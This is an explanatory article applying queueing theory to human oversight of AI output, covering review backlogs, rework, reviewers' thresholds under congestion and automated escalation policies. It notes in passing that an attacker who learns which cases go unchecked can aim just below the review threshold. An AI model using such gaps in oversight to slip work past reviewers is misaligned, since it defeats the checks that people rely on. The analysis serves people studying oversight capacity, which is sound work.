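# Throughput mismatches in AI risk and what queueing theory says about them

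## What is a throughput mismatch, and how do queues behave?

A throughput mismatch exists when work reaches a group of people faster than they can finish it. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, provides methods for calculating how long the line gets, how long each item waits, and how much spare capacity it takes to keep both within bounds. Writers on AI risk have described such mismatches in three places.

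The most familiar mismatch is between AI outputs and verification. AI systems produce code, papers, legal filings and decisions cheaply, but somebody has to check them before anyone can rely on them. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat "human verification bandwidth" as the main limit on growth in an economy full of AI agents, meaning systems that act with broad discretion. In their model, computing power steadily lowers the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much less. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, start from a software team that adopts a coding assistant, and find that the bottleneck moves from writing code to checking it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same mismatch in scientific publishing, where the supply of manuscripts, unlike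 that of editors, reviewers and replications, can grow at will.

A second mismatch is between the rate at which AI systems fail or turn out to have flaws and the rate at which people can find and repair the causes. There is little formal work on this. The closest is *Dynamical models of AI governability* from EleutherAI, a research group that studies large AI models. In its model, a stock of "detect-and-fix coverage" (monitors, audits, filters and correction loops for known kinds of misbehaviour) competes with a growing stock of new ways to fail. The model concerns AI systems that help to build other AI systems, and it does not include a queue of cases awaiting investigation.

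The remaining pair is capabilities and safety research. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that capabilities are outpacing alignment science, the research on steering powerful AI systems and evaluating their risks. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the leading laboratories report capability benchmarks more consistently than safety benchmarks. Because this finding is about what laboratories publish, it is only indirect evidence of how fast either kind of research moves.

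These arguments come from separate literatures, and no established theory unites them. EleutherAI's researchers write that they know of no earlier quantitative treatment of what they call the oversight race, the contest between AI systems and the people who supervise them. The queue model also fits some of the three pairs better than others. Outputs and reviewers' hours are easy to count, but incidents can be counted only when somebody reports them. A new capability is not a discrete task that a safety researcher can complete, so for research the queue is an analogy until someone shows otherwise.

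Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen Telephone Exchange, founded queueing theory in 1909 with a paper that modelled incoming telephone calls as random arrivals.

### Rates, backlog and Little's law

When one reviewer checks the outputs of an AI system, the arrival rate, λ, is the average number of items that come in per hour. The service rate, μ, is the average number she can finish per hour when she always has work. Utilization, ρ, is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, or by the team's total capacity if there are several reviewers. At a utilization of 0.8, the incoming work takes up 80% of her time.

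The backlog is every item that has arrived but isn't finished, including the one under review. An item's waiting time runs from its arrival until someone starts on it, and its total time in the system also includes the review itself. The two are easy to confuse, which hardly matters when a review takes six minutes and the wait takes two hours, but does matter when an investigation takes three weeks.

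Little's law ties these quantities together:

L = λW

Under Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average backlog, λ the arrival rate and W the average time an item spends in the system. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a student who receives 50 emails a day that need an answer and has an average of 150 unanswered messages in her inbox. Dividing 150 by 50 gives an average reply time of three days, so there is no need to time individual messages. The same calculation gives the average delay at a regulator or security team that publishes its caseload and intake but not its delays.

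The law follows from using one area in two ways. When the number of items in the system is plotted against time, the area under the curve divided by the length of the period is the average backlog. Each item adds to that area for as long as it stays, so the area is also the total time all the items have spent in the system, and dividing it by the number of items gives the average time per item. Little (2011) bases his proof on this in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*. The proof makes no assumption about how many reviewers there are, in what order they take the items, or how regular the arrivals are. The law holds exactly for any finite period, even when the arrival rate changes from hour to hour.

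Little's law describes only averages. Little and Graves calculate that a maternity ward with five births a day and an average stay of two and a half days holds 12.5 mothers on average, but they warn that 13 beds would be too few because occupancy varies. More important for mismatches, when the law is applied to a finite period, W (the average time an item spends in the system) counts only the hours within that period. If a review office opens in January with no backlog and its backlog grows until March, the formula holds for the quarter, but W understates how long the items still waiting in March will take in the end. A forecast also needs a model of how items arrive and how long they take.

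### Why the wait grows so fast near full capacity

The simplest such model is the M/M/1 queue. Each M stands for "Markov", or memoryless. The first M means that items arrive at random and independently of one another (a Poisson process). The second means that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The 1 stands for one server, here a single reviewer, who takes items in order of arrival. The line can grow to any length.

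The average time in the system follows in a few lines, in the version that Adan, in *Facility Logistics Management*, gives in his lecture slides. An item that arrives at random finds, on average, L items ahead of it. Each takes 1/μ hours, and then the item needs its own 1/μ. So W = L/μ + 1/μ. By Little's law L equals λW, which turns the equation into W = ρW + 1/μ. Solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

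The average time in the system is therefore one divided by the spare capacity, the gap between what the reviewer can do and what comes in. For a reviewer who finishes 10 items an hour, at six minutes each, the formula gives these values:

| Arrivals per hour | Utilization | Average time in the system | Of which waiting | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 |
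| 8 | 0.80 | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1 hour | 54 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 2 hours | 1 hour 54 minutes | 19 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 10 hours | 9 hours 54 minutes | 99 |

Between the first row and the second, arrivals rise by 60% and an item takes 18 minutes longer. Between the last two rows, arrivals rise by only about 4%, but an item takes eight hours longer. A manager who watched only the number of items reviewed each hour would not notice the delay, because the reviewer keeps up with arrivals in every row.

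The curve bends because a reviewer cannot save idle time for later. If arrivals came exactly seven minutes apart and every review took exactly six, no item would wait. With random arrivals, the reviewer sometimes sits idle for twenty minutes and sometimes receives five items at once. She can clear that burst only with the capacity that the ordinary flow leaves free. At 5 arrivals an hour, she can review five extra items an hour, so a burst of five takes about an hour to clear. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, she can review only a tenth of an extra item an hour, so the same burst takes about 50 hours, and other bursts will arrive in that time. Each halving of the spare capacity doubles the time an item spends in the system, and near full load a very small increase in arrivals is enough to halve it.

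Adan plots simulated runs of such a queue. The number of jobs in the system peaks at about 6 at a utilization of 0.5, at 15 or a little above at 0.9, and at about 100 at 0.95. The runs differ in length, and a longer run has more chances to hit a high peak, so the comparison makes the first queue look somewhat better than it is. Still, a queue with an average backlog of 19 can at times have a backlog five times that size.

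Individual waits vary just as widely. In the M/M/1 queue, the time in the system also follows an exponential distribution, so at 9 arrivals an hour, where the average is one hour, about one item in twenty takes more than three hours. Such delays are a nuisance for many kinds of review, but they become a safety problem when the item under review is an action that somebody may need to undo.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies this to escalation, in which an automated system sends an item to a person for a decision. It models the people on duty as an M/M/c queue, which extends the single-reviewer model to c reviewers. It then compares the expected wait with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo the action without the cost rising. Suppose a payment is reversible for one hour. A reviewer who receives 9.5 cases an hour has a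 stable queue, but on average she opens a case almost an hour after the window closes. Utilization below 1 is therefore necessary for human oversight but often not sufficient. *SARC* proposes adding operators, narrowing the rule for what gets escalated, blocking that class of action outright, or refusing by default.

### Congestion, variability and service time

Real review work is rarely as well behaved as M/M/1. Arrivals cluster around deadlines and product releases, and some items take fifty times as long as others. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that covers such cases with one server. It needs one more quantity, the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of a set of times divided by the square of their average. It equals 0 when all the times are identical and 1 for the exponential distribution. With Ca for the gaps between arrivals and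 Cs for the service times, Kingman's formula for the average waiting time before service starts is

waiting time ≈ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(Ca + Cs)/2] × (1/μ)

The formula multiplies congestion, variability and average service time. It is exact when arrivals are Poisson. For other arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo note that it is reasonably accurate at moderate utilization and becomes exact as utilization approaches 1.

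Congestion, ρ/(1 − ρ), depends only on ρ, the share of the team's time in use. It equals 1 at 50% utilization, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so the last few points of utilization add by far the most congestion. This explains the sharp rise in the table above. A review team can lower congestion by taking in fewer items, adding people or finishing each item sooner.

Managers tend to miss the variability factor because averages do not reveal it. Suppose the reviewer still gets 9 items an hour, arriving at random, and takes an average of six minutes on each. If every review takes exactly six minutes, Cs is 0 and the average wait is 27 minutes. If review times are exponential, the wait is the 54 minutes shown in the table. If nine items in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 42, the average is still six minutes and the reviewer is exactly as busy, but Cs is 4 and the wait rises to 2 hours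 15 minutes, because everything that arrives behind a 42-minute item is held up until that item is done. If the arrivals also come in bursts, for example because an AI agent submits its work in batches, and Ca is 4 as well, the wait is about 3 hours 36 minutes. This is eight times the wait with identical reviews, for the same number of items and the same hours of work. Variability may also help explain why faster AI work can lengthen a queue, since errors that slip through the first time and come back as rework can easily become long items.

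At a given utilization and variability, the average wait is proportional to the average service time, 1/μ. At 90% utilization and a variability factor of 1, a six-minute check waits an average of 54 minutes, and an investigation that takes two working days waits an average of 18 working days. Groups that handle a few large cases therefore need more slack than groups that handle many small ones to respond within the same time. For example, an incident team may have no slack to spare at a utilization that would be low for a call centre.

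More variability makes the wait longer at every load, but as Bartolucci and Vivo point out, the condition for stability is still that utilization is below 1.

### Overload, and where the excess goes

Above that line, the queue never settles into averages like those in the table. Suppose 12 items an hour reach the reviewer, who can finish 10. The backlog grows by 2 items an hour. After a 40-hour week it reaches 80, and a new item waits 8 working hours before she gets to it. After 50 such weeks the backlog is 4,000 items and the wait is 400 working hours, or ten weeks. She has been busy the whole time and has reviewed five of every six items that arrived.

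*AI Space Physics* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI institutions, models the AI oversight backlog as a recursion in which the next backlog equals the current one plus new arrivals minus what reviewers can process, with a minimum of zero. If arrivals exceed review capacity on average, both the backlog and the delay grow without limit. The paper correctly says that stability requires arrivals no greater than capacity, but this condition is not sufficient when arrivals are random. Even at exactly 10 arrivals an hour, our reviewer's queue has no stable length, because bursts add to the backlog and she cannot recover the time she spends idle.

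This is a long-run average, so a stable queue can still be overloaded for a while, and the backlog takes time to clear. If arrivals fall from 12 an hour back to 9, the reviewer reduces the backlog by 1 item an hour and needs two full weeks to clear what built up in one. Surges can be far larger than that. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

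According to Naito, review at the required depth is possible only while the number of items, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, stays within the reviewer time available. The load can therefore rise even when the number of items doesn't, which people often overlook. For example, a patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification counts as one arrival, as does one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references, though the second takes more time to review.

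He also considers a load that keeps growing. If the load grows at a compound rate and capacity grows only linearly, the load eventually exceeds capacity, and adding capacity delays that point surprisingly little. If the load grows by, say, 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years if capacity does not otherwise grow. The result assumes that the growth continues, which no queueing formula can establish, but it explains why a single round of hiring is so often disappointing.

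Four things can happen with the two surplus items an hour: they wait, someone drops them, the reviewer handles everything faster and worse, or someone refuses them on arrival.

Waiting is the default, and it has the advantage of being visible. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications, which found that examination took longer when the office had more work on hand at the time of filing. Waiting does no lasting good in a permanently overloaded queue, because the delay keeps growing, and it does harm whenever an item has a deadline.

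Items can also drop out of a queue. Queueing theorists call it balking when a customer sees a long line and doesn't join it, and reneging when a customer joins and then gives up. Bartolucci and Vivo add that people who tire of waiting may call again or open a second channel, which adds to the queue again. In AI oversight, dropping an item without review shortens the backlog by one whatever happens to the item next, but the consequences differ. A request that stays blocked is a lost service, while code that goes into the product anyway is an unchecked risk.

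The reviewer can speed up instead. To keep up with 12 arrivals an hour, she must bring her average below five minutes. At four and a half minutes, a quarter less than before, her queue is stable again and an item spends 45 minutes in the system. But delay charts don't show what she misses by spending ninety seconds less on each item, and some of it will return as rework. Naito also cites evidence from patent examination that after promotions cut the hours examiners get for each application, they searched less, granted more, and granted patents of lower average validity. Stanford Law School describes an end state in which a human reviewer remains formally assigned but may have lost the practical capacity to examine the system's work. Speeding up is the most dangerous of the four outcomes for safety, because an overseer who looks only at backlog and waiting time will mistake it for success.

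Admission control limits what may enter a queue through caps, fees, entry conditions or a halt. In 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review, and in 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models human back-up for AI systems whose reliability drifts. It concludes that once the work people must handle exceeds what they can do on average, the only solutions are to add capacity or reduce demand at the source.

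Refusing some work lets reviewers examine the rest properly, but those who are turned away get no review. Naito shows that capping reviewers' hours protects the reviewers, but the backlog stays bounded only if the work admitted also stays within the cap. If demand grows at a compound rate, the share admitted then has to fall towards zero. If an office is exactly full today, its capacity is fixed and demand grows at 30% a year, then in under three years it could admit only about half of what it receives, and in ten years about 7%.

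## Why can faster AI work mean longer waits and lighter checks?

So far each item has passed the reviewer only once, but in practice missed errors come back as complaints, failed tests or audit findings, and often the same people have to deal with them. Suppose 8 new items an hour reach the reviewer who can finish 10, and one in five of the items she finishes comes back, including items that have come back before. The 8 items produce 1.6 returns, those produce another 0.32, and the series 8 + 1.6 + 0.32 + … adds up to 10. In general, λ new items an hour with a return probability p make λ/(1 − p) reviews an hour. New work alone would take up 80% of her time, but the returns raise her utilization to 1, and the queue has no stable length.

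Lower return rates also cause delays. Under the M/M/1 assumptions, with returning items going straight to the back of the line, an item spends an average of 30 minutes in this system if nothing returns, an hour if 10% of items return, and two hours if 15% do. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) models services such as hospital wards, where the same patient needs attention several times in one stay. It finds that returns and interruptions lengthen delays significantly under staffing rules meant to keep staff busy and waits short.

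### How a lower average can lengthen the wait

In *Queue & AI* (May 2026), Bartolucci and Vivo include rework in a full model of AI-assisted work. An AI system writes a draft, which takes almost no human time, and a person reviews it for r hours. With probability p she misses an error, and the team later spends R more hours correcting it. Most drafts therefore take r hours of human time and the rest take r + R, for an average of r + p × (average R). Longer review lowers p, but with diminishing returns, because reviewers catch the easiest errors in the first few minutes.

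In the paper's main example, doing a task by hand takes an average of one hour. The AI-assisted route takes half an hour of review, and 15% of drafts come back with an error. Average human time falls to 0.85 hours, which means a correction takes about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. So 85% of tasks take half an hour each, while the others average 2 hours 50 minutes and account for half of all hours worked. The squared coefficient of variation of human time per task rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

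The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait for one server with Poisson arrivals and any distribution of service times. A new task finds the reviewer busy with probability ρ. It then has to wait for the rest of the task in progress, which takes E[T²]/(2E[T]) on average, where E[T] is the average service time and E[T²] the average of its square. The square comes in because long tasks fill more of the day, so a new arrival is more likely to land in the middle of one. In the example, a task that arrives while the reviewer is busy has an even chance of landing behind a failed draft. The task in progress needs another 57 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes under manual work. The new task also waits for those already in line, which by Little's law number λW on average, where W is now the average wait before service. Solving for W gives

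W = λE[T²] / [2(1 − ρ)]

This is the same as Kingman's formula with Poisson arrivals. For one person handling every task, it produces these values, in hours:

| New tasks per hour | Wait, manual | Wait, AI-assisted | Wait plus handling, manual | Wait plus handling, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 2.28 | 2.25 |
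| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |
| 1.1 | no stable value | 13.76 | no stable value | 14.61 |

Manual and AI-assisted tasks wait equally long when about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour. Below that rate, tasks wait longer with AI even though it saves nine minutes of human time on the average task. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap the variance wedge. Above that rate, AI shortens the wait because the reviewer's extra free time outweighs the occasional long correction. At 0.9 tasks an hour, she is free 10% of the time with manual work and 23.5% with AI-assisted work.

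Write s for AI-assisted time as a fraction of manual time, ρ for utilization under manual work, and V for the squared coefficient of variation of each route. AI then shortens the wait only if

1 + V(AI) < (1/s²) × [(1 − ρs)/(1 − ρ)] × [1 + V(manual)]

With s at 0.85 and manual utilization at 0.5, the limit for V(AI) is 0.75, and the example's 1.25 exceeds it. At a utilization of 0.9, the limit rises to about 2.6. A team can therefore absorb a lot of irregular rework if AI saves it a lot of time or if it was already close to full, but not if the saving is small and the team is only half busy.

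Bartolucci and Vivo report only the wait. The wedge looks less serious in the last two columns of the table, which include handling time. By that measure, the AI route in their example is never more than a little over a minute slower, and at most loads it is faster. The wedge matters mainly when somebody needs to open the case quickly, as with an escalated action that people can undo only for a short time.

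### How robust is the longer wait?

All the numbers in Bartolucci and Vivo's example are illustrative, and the most doubtful is the squared coefficient of variation of 0.10 for manual work. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) analysed a year of calls to an Israeli bank. In the last two months, when the records of call length were most reliable, the average call took 201 seconds with a standard deviation of 248, which gives a squared coefficient of variation of about 1.5. The figure was above 1 for each of the four main types of call. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, raising the manual figure to 0.5, a value they use elsewhere in the paper, lowers the crossing from 0.76 tasks an hour to about 0.36. Above about 0.63, the wedge disappears at every load.

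Phone calls differ from document reviews, so the comparison is not quite a fair test of the model. The model assumes that every draft takes half an hour to check, but if tasks differ that much in difficulty, checking times will differ too. A proper test would need both distributions from the same workplace.

The model also treats a team as a single server that works several times as fast as one person. One long correction therefore delays every task behind it, whereas in a real team it occupies one reviewer while the others keep working. With four reviewers and 2 tasks arriving an hour, manual utilization is again 0.5. The pooled formula gives average waits of about 8 minutes for manual work and 11 for AI-assisted work. A common approximation for several servers, which Brown and colleagues also use, gives a little under 3 minutes for both, with a slightly shorter wait for AI-assisted work.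 This calculation is rough, because Gupta, Harchol-Balter and colleagues proved in *On the inapproximability of M/G/K* that with several servers no approximation based only on the mean and variance of service times can be accurate for every distribution. Still, it suggests that the wedge is mostly a problem for bottlenecks of one or two people, such as the only senior engineer who may approve a change. Bartolucci and Vivo name separate junior and senior tiers as one of the most important extensions of the model, since AI may relieve the juniors and overload the seniors.

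The assumption of random arrivals is easier to defend for human callers than for software. Brown and colleagues split the day into six-minute blocks and found that calls within them were very close to Poisson, though the rate changed a good deal over the day. AI agents that submit work in batches would not produce this pattern. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make the wedge worse, but Kingman's formula gives the opposite result if the bursts affect both routes equally. With a squared coefficient of variation of 4 for the gaps between arrivals, and 0.5 tasks an hour, the wait is about 2.05 hours for manual work and 1.65 for AI-assisted work, because the faster route recovers sooner from each burst. Their expectation holds if AI adoption itself causes the bursts, in which case the wait triples from 0.55 hours to 1.65.

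The formula also simplifies the timing of rework by treating a task and any correction as one job done in a single sitting. If corrections come back much later, at times unrelated to the state of the queue, the task and its correction become two shorter jobs. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the average wait per visit then falls to about 0.55 hours, the same as for manual work, although a task that returns has to wait twice.

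The size of the rework tail depends on how good the AI is, which changes quickly. If the share of escaped errors fell from 15% to 9% and each correction took as long as before, the AI route would have shorter waits at every load. There is little experimental evidence on how much extra work AI use causes later. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), one group of developers wrote code with or without an AI assistant, and a second group then had to change it. For code by habitual AI users, earlier use of the assistant had no significant effect on the second group's time. The estimate was 13% faster, with a credible interval from 46% faster to 33% slower. Whether the second developer could finish in one uninterrupted session mattered far more. This is some evidence that AI use doesn't add much later work on average, but the wedge comes from rare failures that take a long time to fix, and a small experiment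 can easily contain none of them. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly note that the variability of AI-assisted work is the hardest of their quantities to estimate, because an organization has to follow many tasks for a long time after they finish.

### How much work must go to AI to rescue an overloaded team?

A team whose manual queue has no stable length first needs to get its utilization below 1. Suppose 1.1 tasks an hour reach a team that can supply one hour of work per hour. If a share x of tasks takes the AI route, the average human time per task is (1 − x) × 1 + x × 0.85, or 1 − 0.15x. The queue is stable only if 1.1 × (1 − 0.15x) is below 1, so x has to exceed 0.1/0.165, or about 61%. With τ for average human time per task on each route and C for the team's capacity, the general condition is

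x > [λτ(manual) − C] / [λ(τ(manual) − τ(AI))]

Sending 61% of tasks to AI only just stops the backlog from growing without limit. The average wait is still about 52 hours at 70%, and falls to nearly 14 hours when every task goes to AI. A team that tries AI on a third of its work and sees no relief may therefore wrongly conclude that the tool is useless. But review and rework still take 0.85 hours per task, so drafting in seconds raises this team's capacity by only 18%, and no share is large enough once arrivals pass 1.18 tasks an hour.

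Within the range where the queue is stable, the best share of tasks to send to AI in the model is always an extreme, because each additional task on the AI route moves the average wait in the same direction. If AI shortens the wait at all, the team should use it for everything. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the team should use it for nothing. This result depends on the assumption that all tasks are alike. A real team would send the routine cases to AI and keep the unusual ones, as Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge.

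*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation with measured times from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Even if drafts were instant, review would limit the speed-up to about 3.7 times. GPT-5, a model from 2025, took about four and a half minutes per draft and beat the expert's own work 39% of the time. If an expert has to redo all the other tasks from scratch after reviewing them, the speed-up shrinks to 1.12 times. Better models leave fewer tasks to redo, but the speed-up can't exceed 3.7 times unless review gets faster.

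Review and rework together must take less time than manual work, but a team can appear to meet this condition by passing its rework to others. In the running example, rework accounts for 0.35 of the 0.85 hours per task. If customers or another department make the corrections, the team records only half an hour per task and, at 1.1 tasks an hour, a comfortable utilization of 55%. Other people then spend about 23 minutes of every hour correcting its mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that using AI then appears to take less work than it does. The warning is especially relevant to safety work, because the people harmed by an error often have no connection to the team that missed it.

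### Why a careful reviewer checks less when she is busy

So far the time spent on each review has been fixed. In practice, a reviewer glances at a draft and decides how closely to look. Vague citations or missing calculations raise her suspicion, and a routine request lowers it. Bartolucci and Vivo write π for the probability she then assigns to an error, and K for the loss if the error escapes. After r hours of review the remaining risk is πe^(−κr), where κ measures how fast checking removes risk. They also put a price θ on an hour of her time, which stands for the delay it imposes on everything else in the queue. She chooses r to minimize

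θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first moments of review reduce the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour and cost θ per hour. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if π exceeds the review threshold

π* = θ/(κK)

The reviewer passes a draft unread if its initial risk of error, π, is below the threshold π*. For a draft above the threshold, the best review time is (1/κ) × ln(π/π*). This lowers the risk to exactly π*, whatever the initial risk, so π* is also the error rate that remains among the drafts she checks.

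Congestion enters through θ. An extra minute per review delays every task behind it, and the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula implies that this added delay grows with 1/(1 − ρ)². Each time spare capacity halves, an hour of review causes about four times as much delay, other things equal, and the threshold rises by the same factor. The reviewer's choices also affect the load, because lighter checks save time now and create rework later. Bartolucci and Vivo look for a value of θ that is consistent with the behaviour it causes. If there is more than one, they report the one with the least congestion.

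Assuming the paper measures time in hours, its example has 0.75 drafts arriving per hour in both cases, but risky drafts make up a larger share in the second. The error probability below which a draft gets no review rises from 0.106 to 0.329, so a draft with a 25% chance of error used to get about 26 minutes of review and now gets none. This happens even though the team isn't close to overloaded, as utilization rises only from 50% to 62%.

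Their parameters also imply results they don't report. Average review time per draft falls by about a third, even though the drafts are riskier, and the share of drafts that leave with an undetected error rises from about 9% to about 32%. The share that nobody checks falls from about 25% to 10% because fewer drafts look safe, so a manager who tracked only how many drafts get a review would see an improvement. If the reviewer had kept the old threshold, undetected errors would have stayed near 10%, but the average wait would have been roughly 2.8 hours instead of 1.8, with utilization still below 80%.

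A conscientious, well-rested reviewer who estimated every risk accurately and didn't trust the machine too much would behave the same way, because each minute she spends on one draft delays other work. Telling her to be more careful would not change the calculation. The threshold would fall if more capacity lowered θ, if better checking tools raised κ, or if K were higher. But if the reviewer or her employer bears only a tenth of the harm from an escaped error, the threshold at a given θ is ten times what it would be if she counted all of it. Her choice is then rational for the office but may be terrible for everyone else.

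Busy periods are often risky too. Bartolucci and Vivo mention urgent legal reviews and the end of a reporting quarter, when the volume of work and the number of unusual cases increase together. More arrivals and harder cases both raise the threshold just when an organization most needs careful checks.

Earlier work on medical and technical diagnosis supports the direction of the result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models a person who can run one more imperfect test or move on to the next customer. Under certain conditions, as the line grows, she should run another test for a narrower range of beliefs about the diagnosis. Sometimes she should even settle on a diagnosis that contradicts the test results, which would never make sense without a queue. Congestion can also change which jobs should go first. *Prioritizing Recurrent Services* (2025)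 models customers who come back. Under light congestion, the best policy favours jobs with a low rate of return visits. Under heavy congestion, it can switch to jobs that clear quickly, even if they tend to come back soon.

It is less clear whether people follow such rules. In the laboratory experiments of *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (2022), participants reacted too little to the queue. They stopped testing too early when it was short and too late when it was long, which led to less accuracy and more congestion than necessary. Real reviewers may therefore lower their standards less under pressure than Bartolucci and Vivo predict, making the backlog longer, and may also check less thoroughly than they have time for when the queue is short.

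Workers can also cut tasks short because they want a break. At the Israeli bank, 7% of calls in the first ten months of the year lasted under ten seconds. The manager discovered that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest, and the share fell to 2% after he took steps to stop it. Brown and colleagues note that such behaviour often results from incentives that reward short calls or a high number of calls. In a log of review times, an approval without reading looks much the same whether the reviewer judged the draft safe or simply wanted a break.

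The model also assumes that errors are unintentional. In fraud detection or security review, an attacker who learns which cases go unchecked can aim just below the threshold, and has more room to do so when congestion raises it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest choosing what to check partly at random, so that no draft is certain to go through unread.

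## At what load can no review policy stay safe?

Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer decides how closely to look at a draft she has already received. An organization can also decide earlier whether a person sees the item at all. In many systems for fraud checks and content moderation, software gives each item a risk score, acts alone on those below a cut-off and escalates the rest. *Operating Imperfect AI*, by Ziyao Wang and Svetlozar Rachev, works out how the cut-off should change with the backlog and the AI's reliability, and when no cut-off is good enough.

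### What one more case costs

In Wang and Rachev's model, tasks arrive at random, each with a risk score s between 0 and 1. A controller (a manager or a program) either automates each task or escalates it. The controller has access to the backlog q and the AI's current reliability state θ, which switches at random between good and bad periods. In a bad period, a task with the same score has a higher expected loss, for example because fraudsters have changed their methods and nobody has retrained the AI yet.

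Automating a task costs c(s, θ), the expected loss from an error. Escalating it costs a review fee, F, and adds one case to the queue. If V(q, θ) is the total expected cost from now on, with later costs discounted, the controller should escalate when

c(s, θ) ≥ F + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

The term in brackets is the shadow price of capacity, the amount that one more case adds to total future costs. The review threshold is the score at which the two sides are equal. In the paper's simulation, an error in a good period costs 50s² and the fee is 2. At a shadow price of zero, the controller escalates every task with a score above 0.2. At a shadow price of 6, the threshold rises to 0.4.

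The shadow price rises with the backlog because an extra case delays the tasks that arrive after it and before the queue next empties, and a long queue takes longer to empty. The threshold therefore rises too, as it does for Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer. When the queue is long, the controller automates tasks that it would escalate when the queue is short, so fewer tasks join the queue. The paper's proof is loose where it treats the lower of two convex curves as convex, but the result is standard for queues with controlled admission.

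A drop in reliability can lower or raise the threshold for escalation. Automation becomes more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold and escalate more. But if the bad period is likely to last, many more risky cases will arrive, so reviewers' time becomes more valuable and the controller has a reason to save it by raising the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the smallest rise in the cost of automation, across all risk scores, is at least as large as the largest rise in the shadow price of reviewers' time, across all backlogs.

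That assumption is very strict. In the paper's simulation, the cost of an error doubles from 50s² to 100s² in bad periods. For a task with a score of zero, that is no rise at all, so the assumption holds only if the shadow price never rises either. But the proof needs the comparison only at the old threshold. With the simulation's costs, the threshold falls as long as the shadow price in the bad period is less than twice its good-period value plus 2. If it rises further, the cost-minimizing policy sends people fewer cases of a given risk when the AI is least reliable.

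Wang and Rachev write that earlier research on when an AI should defer to people mostly treats a human review as a fixed burden, however busy the reviewers are. That is broadly true, but Lykouris and Weng (2024) had already modeled congestion in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Their algorithm sends a post to a reviewer if the expected harm of deciding without one outweighs the delay, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. Lykouris and Weng also include an effect that Wang and Rachev leave for later work. Because the AI learns from reviewers' decisions, a controller that sends them fewer cases under heavy load also collects less of the data that would make the AI more reliable.

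### How much does a moving threshold help?

Wang and Rachev simulate 10,000 minutes of a content-moderation service. Ten tasks arrive a minute, and five reviewers finish 1.2 each, or 6 in total (the paper's figure of 7.5 is a slip). Good periods last 20 minutes on average and bad ones 5, so the AI is unreliable a fifth of the time. They compare three policies:

| Policy | Average cost | Average backlog | Severe error rate |
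|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold moves with the backlog only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold moves with backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The full policy costs 55% less than the fixed threshold, and the policy in the second row already achieves nearly all of that saving. Tracking reliability as well saves only another 3.5%, but it cuts severe errors by 45%.

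The fixed threshold was a weak baseline, though. The paper attributes massive queues during bursts to it, yet its average backlog is the shortest of the three. A backlog of 0.22 means that the policy escalates only about one task in forty, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.64. With the paper's own cost functions, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would escalate 42% of tasks, keep the reviewers 70% busy and cost about 23, less than either adaptive policy in the table. The simulation probably contains an error, because the best adaptive policy should not cost more than a fixed one. The results show that automating almost everything has a high cost, but they are poor evidence that a moving threshold beats a sensible fixed one.

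### The capacity boundary

In the simulation every error has a price, so the controller can always shorten the queue by automating more and paying for the mistakes. A safety rule takes that option away. Suppose the organization requires the expected loss from automated tasks to stay below some tolerance. Each reliability state then has a highest permissible threshold, and every task above it must go to a person. The average rate of such mandatory work is

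required rate = sum over states of (share of time in the state) × λ × (share of tasks that need a person in it)

If the required rate is below the team's total service rate, at least one policy obeys the rule and keeps the backlog finite. Wang and Rachev prove that if the required rate is higher, either the backlog grows without limit or the controller breaks the rule. Better thresholds can't prevent this, because the controller has already automated everything the rule allows. Both outcomes have precedents in drug and patent review.

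Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 items an hour. In normal periods 4% of them need human review, and in bad periods, which take up a fifth of the time, 15% do. That is 40 items an hour in normal periods and 150 in bad ones, for an average of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 150 = 62. A team that can review 60 an hour has a third of its capacity to spare in normal periods, but its average load is still more than it can handle.

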